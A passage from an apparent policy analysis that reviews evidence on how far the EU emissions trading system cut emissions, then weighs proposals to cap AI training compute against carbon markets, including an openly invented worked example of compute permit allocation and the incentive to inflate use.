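Two checks support the result. When Bayer and Aklin moved the start date by up to five years in either direction, they could not reproduce the effect. They also found no fall in emissions from transport, which the system did not cover. Their model accounts for economic growth and for crises that hit some countries harder than others, but the sectors it uses for comparison are still very unlike steelmaking.

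Biancalani and colleagues (2024) instead compared Europe's industrial emissions with those of seven countries elsewhere, including the United States and Japan. Bogachev and Venmans report that this method gave an average cut of 15.4%, rising to roughly 35% by 2020. The method avoids comparing factories with cars, but American shale gas and Japan's nuclear closures changed emissions in the comparison countries, some of which also had their own climate policies.

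### Estimates for plants and firms

Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2022), in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, found that the system cut emissions by about 10% in 2005–2012. They matched plants in the system with similar plants outside it, using pollution registers from France, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain that include many plants too small for the system. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper, gives cuts of 6% for Phase I and 15% for Phase II. The overall estimate rests on only 408 installations, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Other versions of the calculation gave cuts of 6% to 12%.

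The most detailed evidence comes from French manufacturing. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) linked records of firms' fuel use, taxes and imports going back to the 1990s. They paired 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same industry that had been similar in 2000. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in Phase I and 16% in Phase II relative to the unregulated firms. These cuts averaged 5.4 million tonnes a year, which was 28% of the fall in French industrial emissions from their 2004 level, or 47% of the fall relative to their earlier trend.

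Even after matching, a typical regulated firm had emitted about two and a half times as much in 2000 as the firm it was matched with. When Colmer and colleagues required a much closer match, they lost almost half the sample and the effect was no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for Phase I still showed a cut. In an earlier working paper, they had estimated the cut after Phase I at only 8% to 12%.

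Other national studies disagree more. In Germany, Petrick and Wagner found that regulated manufacturers had cut emissions by 20% or more, but Gerster and colleagues later found no reduction. Klemetsen and colleagues estimated a 30% cut in Norway during Phase II, but their sample was small. Calel found no effect in Britain up to 2012, and Jaraitė and Di Maria found none in Lithuania up to 2010. The Lithuanian result is easy to believe, since plants there needed less than half of their allowances in 2005.

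Bogachev and Venmans repeated the four-country comparison with data up to 2023 and a much larger sample. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. Its 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, except for Bayer and Aklin, who report their own ranges.

| Study | Period | Estimated cut | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Aklin | 2008–2016 | 11.5% | 5% to 17% |
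| Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans | 2005–2012 | 10% | 2% rise to 20% cut |
| Colmer and colleagues | Phase I | 14% | 3% to 22% |
| Colmer and colleagues | Phase II | 16% | 2% to 27% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | Phase II | 12% | 1% to 22% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | Phase III | 18% | 9% to 27% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | 2021–2023 | 41% | 21% to 57% |

Estimates of the reduction in emissions during Phase II are similar, at 12% to 16%, and their uncertainty ranges are so wide that the differences between them mean little. The studies differ more on Phase I, with estimates from no reduction in Lithuania to 14% in France. They also differ on individual countries, where samples are small and a few large plants can determine the result.

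The jump in emission cuts after 2020 fits the much higher allowance price, but its size is uncertain. Almost half of the regulated plants in the matched sample are British, and these have been in Britain's own system since 2021. Bogachev and Venmans find that the largest quarter of plants made much deeper cuts than the rest. When they give every plant equal weight, the average cut for 2008–2023 falls from 20% to 12%. Without the Dutch plants, their main method no longer gives a statistically significant result.

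The estimate that the system has saved about four billion tonnes of emissions since 2008 comes from applying percentage cuts found in a sample to the whole system. The sample is a weak basis for that total because it consists mostly of small plants from four countries, none of which depends on coal as Poland does.

### Pooling the evidence

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 77 estimates from 13 studies of the EU system. The pooled estimate was a 7.3% cut in emissions, with a 95% range of 4.0% to 10.5%. The search for studies ended in March 2022, so the result mostly describes the years of low prices.

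They judged 46% of the studies they reviewed, across 21 carbon pricing schemes, to have a medium or high risk of bias, for example because of a poor comparison group. Leaving out the weaker studies barely changed the EU figure. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals favour statistically significant results. Correcting for it lowered the average emissions cut across all schemes from 10.4% to 6.8%.

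A 2021 review by Green, which critics of carbon pricing often cite, estimated that pricing cuts emissions by 0% to 2% a year. A cut of 1% a year adds up to almost 8% after eight years, so the two reviews' findings are closer than they look.

A pooled effect of around 7% is smaller than most of the individual estimates in the table, and it is probably the safer estimate of the system's effect in its first decade. The effect is well above zero but accounts for only a small part of the total fall in emissions.

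### Shifted output

A firm can cut emissions at a regulated plant by moving production to an exempt one. This does not help the climate, and it distorts comparisons between regulated and exempt plants. Suppose two such plants each emit 100,000 tonnes, and the firm moves work that causes 10,000 tonnes from the regulated plant to the exempt one. The regulated plant then emits 90,000 tonnes and the exempt plant 110,000. Comparing the two suggests a cut of 18%, although total emissions are unchanged.

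Colmer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by counting emissions for whole firms, including their exempt plants. Bogachev and Venmans left out companies that owned both regulated and exempt plants. Neither approach accounts for production shifting between competing firms. Barrows and colleagues modelled competition between French firms and found that the system reduced the emissions of unregulated firms by less than 1%. If production had moved to those firms, their emissions should have risen.

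Production could also have moved abroad. Colmer and colleagues found no significant rise in imports by regulated firms, and calculated that imports could explain at most a tenth of the Phase II fall in emissions per unit of value added. Value added is a firm's revenue minus what it spends on materials, so it should fall if the firm starts buying parts it used to make, but they found no significant drop.

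This evidence is better for Phase II than for Phase I. Based on the standard errors, the effect on value added in Phase I could have been anywhere between a fall of about 20% and a rise of 12%, while in Phase II it was at worst a fall of about 6%. The OECD likewise reports no harm to profits or employment across more than 3,000 matched firms, and finds that revenue rose.

These results come from years when allowances were cheap and industry received most of them free, so firms had little reason to leave. They are weak evidence about what happens at €80 a tonne with less free allocation, as the OECD also cautions.

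### Overlapping policies

Subsidies for wind and solar power cut emissions from power stations whether or not carbon has a price. This has little effect on the French study, which leaves out power stations, but could greatly affect estimates that cover whole sectors.

Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they added renewable electricity production to their model, but this adjustment probably misses much of renewable energy's effect on power stations. Their method estimates how the added variable affects emissions from sectors outside the trading system, such as transport. A new wind farm barely changes those emissions but can replace coal power directly. Part of the 1.2 billion tonne cut may therefore be due to subsidies rather than the trading system.

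Eslahi, Creti and Sanin, in *Mission Accomplished?*, studied power stations without a comparison group. They predicted emissions from electricity demand, weather, fuel prices, wind and solar output and other policies. Bogachev and Venmans report that this method gave an estimated cut of 19% in Phase III. The result supports the view that the system cut emissions beyond the effect of renewable energy, provided that the relationships between these factors and emissions from before 2005 still held a decade later.

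Other influences make the estimates too low. The economist Marchioro notes that most studies compare regulated firms with unregulated ones, so they miss any effect shared by both groups. For example, power companies passed the carbon price on to all their customers, which gave exempt firms a reason to save electricity too. Since about 2015, the four countries in Bogachev and Venmans' sample have also introduced policies that burden exempt plants more than regulated ones.

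Bogachev and Venmans therefore consider their estimate a lower bound. That is reasonable for the biases they list, but chance or badly matched plants could still have made the estimate too large.

### Why a low price could still matter

A small carbon price can lead a firm to make an investment it would otherwise narrowly reject. Suppose a new boiler costs €1 million and each year saves €250,000 of coal and 8,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would pay for itself in four years. In interviews with French managers, the median limit for such investments was three years, so a firm with that limit would turn it down. At an allowance price of €10 a tonne, the boiler saves another €85,000 a year and pays for itself in just under three years. Once installed, it continues to reduce coal use and emissions even if the allowance price collapses.

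In Colmer and colleagues' model, a firm can keep its old equipment, pay more for energy and produce less, or it can pay a fixed cost to switch to equipment that uses less energy and may be more productive. If enough firms switch, emissions fall without a loss of output, which is the pattern in the French data. Regulated firms also roughly doubled their spending on cleaner production equipment relative to their partners, and they did not switch noticeably to gas or bought electricity. The spending data cover only some of the firms and begin in 2001.

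Expectations about future prices can also lead firms to cut emissions. While Phase I allowances were becoming worthless, Phase II allowances still traded at around €15 to €20, and a manager choosing a boiler in 2006 had more reason to consider the Phase II price. This may explain why French firms made some of their largest cuts around the end of Phase I.

Bayer and Aklin argue that firms kept cutting emissions when prices were low because they believed the EU would make carbon expensive later. Low prices are compatible with that belief if investors demand a high return for holding allowances. Since owners can bank allowances, an expected price rise should raise today's price, but a high required return limits the increase. At 10% a year, a price of €7 today is consistent with €18 in ten years and €47 in twenty, which matters to the owner of a furnace that will run for thirty years. Bayer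 and Aklin did not test whether firms reasoned this way.

Some firms may have started to save energy simply because they had to measure and report their emissions every year, but the evidence for this is limited. In a 2009 survey of 140 French manufacturers, regulated firms were more likely than others to say they had improved their use of process heat. However, regulated firms use more heat to begin with, which may explain the difference.

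Free allowances seem to have weakened many firms' incentive to cut emissions. In theory they should not, because a plant can sell any allowances it saves. The OECD reports no significant cuts at plants that received more allowances than they needed, even though a plant that cuts deeply is more likely to end up with spare ones. De Jonghe and colleagues found that after the price rose in 2017–2019, firms with a small share of free allowances cut emissions by 7% more than firms with a large share.

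The system may have increased low-carbon research even where it did not cut emissions. Calel found that regulated British firms increased research spending by 20% to 30% and filed 100 to 150 additional low-carbon patents. Across Europe, Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that low-carbon innovation increased, by 30% according to the OECD and by roughly 10% according to Bayer and Aklin. A patented invention can take years to change how a plant runs, and other firms may also use it, so its benefits may never appear in a comparison of regulated and unregulated plants.

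The cuts also helped to keep the price low. If Bayer and Aklin are right that the system cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, plants had that many more allowances to spare, equal to almost three quarters of the number in circulation at the end of 2017. Without the invalidation that the 2018 reform introduced, firms could have used all of those allowances later and undone the cuts.

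## Proposals to cap AI compute and how far the comparison with carbon holds

Governments could limit AI compute with a ceiling or an aggregate cap. A ceiling applies to each training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or to each cluster of chips. An aggregate cap, like the EU's cap on emissions, applies to the total that all developers use in a period. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, any number of developers can each train a model just below the limit, so a newcomer doesn't reduce what others can use. Under an aggregate cap of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, ten such runs use up nearly all of it, and an eleventh developer has to get permits from one of the first ten to do the same.

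### Ceilings and production quotas

Most proposals for international agreements rely on ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, one of which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Four prohibit training runs above a fixed size, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal. The other four deal with verification and leave the size open. Only two of the eight include caps on AI chip production, which would limit total compute.

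Even a "global compute cap" can mean a ceiling on each AI system rather than on total compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and require safeguards above 10²¹. It would not limit how many systems developers could build below the ban's threshold. Governments would review that threshold at least once a year, and the draft describes both thresholds as imperfect proxies.

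*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same ceiling, slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would also let a governing council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips. Owners could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but no country could stockpile enough to break out of the agreement quickly. The article that allows this limit has no rule for dividing it among manufacturers or countries. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and see no political will yet for such an agreement.

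*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to setting a total and allocating it. Under an international agreement, governments would give their chipmakers production quotas and adjust them as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. The quotas are modelled on OPEC's oil quotas and the American quotas for controlled drugs, which follow projected legitimate use. Exporting countries would also limit how many chips each buyer could get. The plan for production quotas has no formula for a country's share and no rule for admitting a new chipmaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will may be missing and that some of the hardware controls they want need years of research.

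### Two designs borrowed from carbon markets

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a true aggregate cap. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, limit the compute available for them in each period, and auction tradable permits. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run:

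Permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Suppose the regulator issues 1,000 permits, each worth one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1. Developers can use 1,250 units in total if all their multipliers are 0.8, but only 800 if they are all 1.25. The cap therefore fixes risk-weighted compute, and the physical amount depends on how evaluators score the developers. Christoph favours compute as a measure partly because judging what a model can do is subjective, but setting the multiplier requires much the same judgement.

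He also warns that "compute is not harm", that developers could split their work into runs too small to need permits, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. The article mentions over-allocation in carbon markets but has no rule for resetting the cap between periods.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, leave training alone because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. Their scheme covers inference, the computation that runs a finished model for its users. Their aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and each company would receive free yearly allowances measured in units of power:

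Allowances = company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the compute the company uses, and the benchmark is a standard amount of power per unit of compute. The assistance factor can reward clean electricity or penalise past violations and monopolistic behaviour. The table shows three companies of equal size, with the benchmark and assistance factor both set to 1.

| Company | Compute used | Power per unit | Allowances received | Allowances needed | Left to sell |
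|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Inefficient | 100 | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | −20 |

If all three double their compute, the government hands out 600 allowances instead of 300. The EU scales such claims down to fit a limit. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme has no such step, so it limits power per unit of compute but not total compute. Under their formula, a falling benchmark doesn't necessarily reduce total compute, although they expect both to fall as companies become more efficient. If the benchmark and the companies' actual power use both drop by 20%, the allowances cover as much compute as before.

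Measuring output in compute also weakens the incentive to use less of it. A cement works receives free allowances for the clinker it produces, whereas this scheme would give them for compute used, which is the equivalent of fuel burned. A company that learned to answer the same questions with half the computation would eventually receive half the allowances.

A mathematical model in the paper shows companies using less compute once allowances have a price. In the model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of each unit of compute:

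Compute used = (k ÷ (running cost + allowance price))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. If k is 1 and the running cost is 0.01, the company uses 10 units without an allowance price and about 7 with a price of 0.01. A tax of 0.01 would have the same effect. In the model, each company's allocation is fixed. But under the allocation formula, a company that matches the benchmark uses one allowance for an extra unit of compute and earns about one more when the government next counts its output, so its incentive to cut back would be much weaker than in the model.

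Companies could bank unused allowances, but the model covers a single year and omits banking. The promised help for small firms is doubtful too. Only companies above a set level of compute would receive allowances, so a start-up below that level would have none to sell. Among participants, large firms might well be the main sellers, since the paper reports that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Bornstein and Bedi concede that regulation could slow growth, burden small companies and weaken national security, and they find that their scheme leaves a company better off only if its allocation is large enough.

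### The American country allocations

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest a government has come to a compute quota for a set period. It determined who could import advanced chips, how many they could import and where they could use them, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sales to 18 close allies were unlimited, while most other countries could each import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, whatever the size of their economy. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

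The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, measured the allocations in processing performance, so a faster chip used more of an allocation. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the count began on 1 January 2025, and each approved licence used part of the host country's allocation. The first companies to get licences could therefore leave little for later ones. BIS described a three-year roadmap but set no allocations for future years, because security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

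The allocations limited a country's imports only loosely. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs didn't count toward the allocation, so a country could have imported more than its allocation through thirty such orders. Companies that met strict security standards could get separate limits of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, more than six times the standard country figure. Once a company had this status, its new chips no longer counted against the country's allocation.

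The export requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS told its officials not to enforce them and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). No country's allocation reached a second period, so we can study the rule's design but not how its quotas worked in practice.

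### Measuring use

A compute regulator could start with records that companies already keep for their own purposes. Cloud providers track compute by the GPU-hour and bill for it, as Christoph points out, although a developer that owns its chips has only internal logs, not billing records. For carbon, governments before 2005 had to ask firms what they emitted, and Phase I over-allocation resulted partly from the answers.

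A GPU-hour isn't a fixed amount of compute. For Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision, Bornstein and Bedi use a maximum of 134 trillion operations a second, while Scher and colleagues use 989 trillion. The lower figure describes the chip's general-purpose circuits and the higher one its specialised matrix units. The same hour could count about seven times as much under one rule as under another. The draft treaties also use different units, with Miotti counting 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues converting to 16-bit ones. Regulators could set a single definition, but any definition would favour some companies' chips over others.

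Hidden use is a harder problem, because chips are easier to conceal than a cement kiln. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that more work would identify most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings. If an owner actively conceals a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-H100 figure on a single analysis, and they examine only technical obstacles, not legal or commercial ones.

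A unit of compute is also a weaker measure of harm than a tonne of carbon dioxide, which warms the climate equally whoever emits it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by three each year, so a constant cap would permit increasingly capable models.

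### Chips that last for years

A chip, unlike an allowance, can be reused for several years, so a limit on production acts slowly. If chipmakers produce five million chips a year and each lasts four years, there are 20 million in use. Halving production reduces that number to 17.5 million after one year and to 10 million only after four.

A cap on the use of chips takes effect at once but leaves some of them idle. The EU can cancel surplus allowances by deleting them from a registry, but idle chips stay in their owners' data centres and can be used again if the cap fails. This is why Scher and colleagues want to limit chip production as well as training.

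Chip production is easier to control than emissions in that it depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator could count chips at a few factories, much as ETS2 will count fuel at fuel suppliers.

Banking permits is riskier for training compute than for carbon. Whether a plant emits 100,000 tonnes in one year or over five makes fairly little difference to the climate. But a developer that saved permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for five years could use them all on one run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest runs are the most dangerous, an aggregate cap with banking would also need a ceiling on each run.

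### A cap on growing demand

The EU set its caps for industries whose emissions were roughly stable or falling, and still misjudged demand. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If a regulator expected demand to grow fourfold a year and it grew 4.5-fold, demand after five years would be 80% above the forecast. A far smaller mismatch started the price collapse in Phase I.

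Power use is easier to forecast than compute. International Energy Agency figures quoted by Christoph imply that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 15% a year until 2030. A forecast of 15% annual growth would be only 9% too low after five years if the true rate were 17%. Allowances in units of power would therefore need less correction, but they would let compute grow as chips became more efficient.

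A government that wants to hold compute below demand can set the cap without forecasting demand. The cap would then be more likely to cause a severe shortage than a surplus, with high permit prices and constant pressure to loosen it. A slump in AI investment could still leave permits unused, as the recession left EU allowances unused after 2008.

### A few large developers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Having so few developers makes inspection simpler than in the EU system, but it could leave almost no market for permits. Months might pass without a trade, and a developer preparing a run would need many permits at once.

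Developers could also use the permits to keep rivals out. Suppose a newcomer needs ten permits, and a developer has ten to spare that would sell for €1 million each. If the developer expects the new competitor to cost it €50 million in profit, it will keep the permits rather than sell them for €10 million. In a carbon market with thousands of cement works and power stations, the newcomer could find a seller that the sale wouldn't hurt, but with only five AI developers there might be none. Christoph expects trading to direct compute to its most valuable uses, but here the highest bid might reflect the value of excluding a competitor.

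A small number of developers would also complicate free allocation. An EU-style benchmark is based on the most efficient 10%, which would be half a company if there were five developers. Each company would also know in advance who would gain and who would lose from any change to a formula.

### Countries without a common legislature or court

EU governments can outvote a member that opposes a tighter cap, and a court can rule on who had the power to set it, as it did for Poland and Estonia. A worldwide compute cap would have no such vote or court. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court would have automatic jurisdiction.

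Scher and colleagues give the main decisions to a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any change, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body. That body's head could change the training ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. If the two governments disagreed about a reset, the old limit would stay in force, whereas the EU's cap keeps falling while governments disagree.

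Moving computation abroad is also easier than moving a steelworks, because a data centre can serve customers in another country over the internet. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose free allowances to discourage it. Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, but they worry that a member could build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Britain's plants moved to a British cap when it left the EU system, whereas a country that left a compute agreement would keep its chips and could start using them without any cap.

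## A compute quota reset between two periods, worked through

This case and its numbers are invented. A regulator caps the compute developers may use each year and issues permits for one unit each (say, 10²⁴ FLOP). It has no measured record of anyone's use, so it asks for forecasts, as EU governments did before 2005. Developers A, B and C forecast 500, 300 and 200 units a year. The regulator sets the cap at 1,000 a year for three years, holds back 50 a year for newcomers and shares the other 950 in proportion to the forecasts.

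All three developers then use less than they forecast. A newcomer, D, takes 20 permits a year from the reserve and uses them all.

| Developer | Forecast | Permits per year | Measured use | Spare per year | Spare after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 475 | 400 | 75 | 225 |
| B | 300 | 285 | 260 | 25 | 75 |
| C | 200 | 190 | 180 | 10 | 30 |
| D | None | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 860 | 110 | 330 |

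The reserve also has 90 unclaimed permits. A holds two thirds of the spare permits because its forecast was the furthest off. The regulator can't tell from these figures whether A exaggerated, lost customers or learned to do the same work with less compute.

### Resetting the cap

The regulator now has a measured figure, 860 a year, and makes it the cap for the next three years. This example leaves out the adjustment for expected growth and efficiency that the European Commission made to its measured figure in 2006. The regulator holds back 5% of the cap, or 43 permits, for newcomers and shares the other 817 in proportion to measured use. A gets 380, B 247, C 171 and D 19, which is 95% of what each used.

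How tight this cap is depends on what happens to the 330 spare permits.

| Treatment of the 330 spare permits | Average yearly supply | Compared with measured use |
|---|---|---|
| All carry over | 970 | 13% above |
| All lapse | 860 | Equal |
| A reserve withdraws 24% of the remaining stock each year | About 908 | 6% above |
| All carry over, and the regulator deducts them from the new cap | 860 | Equal |

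Full carry-over, the EU's rule since Phase II, postpones most of the tightening. If unused permits lapse instead, their price falls towards zero once developers see that there are more than they need. The price then jumps on the first day of the new period, when developers hold 43 fewer permits than they used the year before.

Applied to a stock of 330 permits, the 24% rule from the EU's Market Stability Reserve removes 79 in the first year, 60 in the second and 46 in the third, leaving about 145. But the EU withholds allowances from auctions, and this regulator holds no auctions. It would have to cut free permits by almost 10% in the first year, and D would lose some even though it never had a surplus. The EU's reserve also takes in allowances only when the number in circulation exceeds a threshold, which in 2019 was a little under half of the cap. A threshold in the same proportion would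 be around 390 permits here, so a stock of 330 would not trigger a withdrawal.

Deducting the spare permits lowers the new cap to 750 a year. Counting its old permits, A would have about 406 a year, more than it uses. C would have 159 but need 180. A would still be benefiting from its high forecast six years after making it.

### Admitting a second newcomer

Another newcomer, E, now wants 60 permits a year, but the reserve has only 43.

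With a queue, E takes all 43 permits each year and waits for more. Over three years it gets 129 permits instead of 180. If another newcomer had applied a day earlier for 30 permits a year, E would get 13 a year. A partial grant is worth less to a developer planning one large training run than to a company serving customers, because the developer has to train a smaller model or save up permits and train later.

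E could buy the missing 17 permits a year, or 51 over the period. If the old permits have lapsed, the other developers are already short, and one of them has to cut back further to sell to E. If the old permits carry over, there are 330 of them, but the other developers need 129 to keep up their present use. B can spare 36 over the three years and C only three, so E can reach 60 a year only if A sells, or if B or C uses less compute. The danger in a market with so few developers is that A may prefer not to sell, to keep a competitor small.

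Adding the 90 unclaimed permits to the reserve raises it to 73 a year. E gets its 60, and 13 are left for someone else. No existing developer loses any permits, but supply rises by 30 a year, or 3.5%. If the regulator also lets the 330 carry over in full, supply averages 1,000 a year over the three years, the same as under the old cap.

The unclaimed permits are the best source in this case, because E doesn't have to depend on a rival and the regulator had already set them aside for newcomers. Combined with the 24% withdrawal, they would bring supply to about 938 a year, close to the 920 that all five developers want. A regulator that can't accept any use above 860 could instead raise the reserve from 5% to 7% of the cap, which would give E its 60 and reduce the other developers' permits by about 2%.

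### The incentive to inflate use

Now suppose developers know that their use will determine their next allocation. The regulator averages each developer's use over three years and uses that average to set its annual allocation for the next three. If a developer uses one extra unit in one year, its average rises by a third of a unit. It then gets an extra third of a permit in each of the next three years, which adds up to one free permit before scaling.

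Scaling reduces this return, especially for large developers. If the regulator has fixed the new cap at 860 in advance, a developer that uses more also dilutes the value of its own past use:

Later permits per extra unit = 0.95 × (1 − developer's share of total use)

A, with 47% of total use, earns about half a permit per extra unit, and D earns 0.93.

Suppose A uses its 75 spare units a year on meaningless work. Its new allocation rises from 380 to 415, while B's falls from 247 to 227 and C's from 171 to 157. If B and C do the same with their spare units, A gets 400, B 240 and C 160. B and C are then worse off than if nobody had inflated their use, but either would get even less if it alone stopped. Together the three waste 110 units a year. If the regulator also based the total on measured use, it would set the new cap at 970 instead of 860.

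Whether this pays depends on what a permit is worth today. Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005), in *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency*, give the rule for carbon:

Cost of using a permit now = today's price − permits earned later × discount factor × later price

The net cost of emitting a tonne can be negative. In one example, firms in 2004, before carbon had a price, saw an even chance of receiving 0.7 allowances in 2008 for each tonne they emitted. At an expected price of €20 per allowance, each extra tonne was worth about €4 to them.

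Suppose a permit will cost €1 million in the second period and interest is 10% a year. If old permits lapse and are nearly worthless, D can buy one from A for almost nothing, use it and gain later permits worth about €700,000 today. D therefore profits from inflating its use as long as running a unit of compute costs less than about €700,000.

Carry-over removes this temptation, since D could keep the permit and have a whole one later instead of using it up to earn 0.93 of one. But this holds only because the averaging period is as long as the allocation period. If the regulator based three years of permits on a single year's use, an extra unit of use in that year could earn almost three permits, and D could gain from wasting compute even with carry-over.

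A milder distortion remains, because later permits offset part of the cost of compute that is only slightly useful. In a simulation of British power stations, Neuhoff and colleagues found that returning 0.7 allowances for each tonne emitted halved the system's effect on emissions. They fixed the allowance price in advance and considered 0.7 high. If the cap is fixed and binding, total use can't rise, so the permit price rises instead. Suppose an extra unit of compute is worth €100,000 to a small developer after running costs. With the same return and interest rate as D, and a constant permit price, the developer would pay about €330,000 for a permit.

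*Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, a working paper, likewise found that the price would probably be several times the cost of cutting emissions. The published version, *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* (Rosendahl 2008), notes an earlier finding that such a scheme can still cut emissions at the lowest cost if it is closed and every firm faces the same rules. Countries that shared a compute market but used different allocation rules would not meet that condition. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* found that updating works much like a fixed baseline, even when firms can enter and leave. But a newcomer such as E would have to pay the inflated price at once and wait years for the free permits that offset it.

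People already inflate AI use when someone rewards it. Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard that counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). The company dropped the leaderboard in May 2026. These employees did not pay for the computing, whereas a developer would, so the episode doesn't show that companies would do the same. It does suggest that meaningless use is easy to produce, and unlike the extra clinker that cement makers produced to get free allowances, it leaves no physical product to store or sell.

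### Three remedies

The regulator could base shares on a year before the scheme began, since firms can no longer change that year's data. The European Commission's *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005) told governments not to use Phase I data for individual plants, so that plants would not receive less for having cut their emissions. The regulator can still use recent data to set the total. Grubb and Neuhoff point out that this need not distort firms' decisions if individual shares are based on something else, though it may intensify disputes over those shares.

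An early baseline suits an industry where firms keep roughly the same rank. Suppose A used 360 units in the year before the scheme, B 200 and C 40. C would then get about 54 permits a year, although it now uses 180, and D would get none. This matters for frontier AI because its cumulative computing power doubles every six months, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). At that pace, the ten-year delay that Åhman and colleagues proposed for carbon would span 20 doublings.

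Efficiency benchmarks would reward developers for output instead of compute use. If A and B served equal numbers of customers, each would get about 314 permits a year. A would have to buy 86 or become more efficient, while B could sell 54. But output is hard to define. Bornstein and Bedi propose counting the compute itself, which would bring back the incentive to inflate it. Developers can inflate token counts too. Counting only work that outside customers pay for would be harder to manipulate, but a training run may have no customers for months. The European Commission thought EU-wide benchmarks were not ready for Phase II, even for steel and cement.

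Under an auction, developers get no permits for past use. A pays the full price for every unit it wastes, and E bids for 60 permits on the same terms as everyone else, without a reserve. Grubb and Neuhoff rank auctions as the least distorting way to allocate permits and shares based on past emissions as the most distorting. Auctioning only half of the permits would also help, reducing the small developer's payment from €330,000 to about €150,000.

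Auctions are the strongest remedy for inflated use, but richer rivals could outbid E. A limit on how many permits one developer may buy would reduce that risk. An early baseline could work for the first reset, before developers have had a chance to respond, but it would soon be out of date.

### How far the results depend on the numbers

E depends on A because of the particular figures in this example. If B had used 250 units a year instead of 260, B could have sold E all the permits E lacked. The 13% excess depends on how wrong the forecasts were and assumes that use stays flat. If the existing developers' use grew by just under 4% a year, they would need all 330 carried-over permits by the end of the second period, even without E.

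The return of one permit for each extra unit follows from averaging over three years and allocating for three. It would be the same if both periods were five years, and it does not depend on the developers' forecasts or use.

At the growth rate that Growiec and colleagues cite, demand would quadruple in a year, from 860 to 3,440 units, and the spare permits would hardly matter. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on a scenario for an international AI agreement, quotes a passage in which governments let compute production grow fourfold a year and permits still become the expensive bottleneck. In such a shortage, A would have no spare permits, and E could not rely on leftovers from the old reserve. The regulator would have to take E's permits from developers that wanted to use them.
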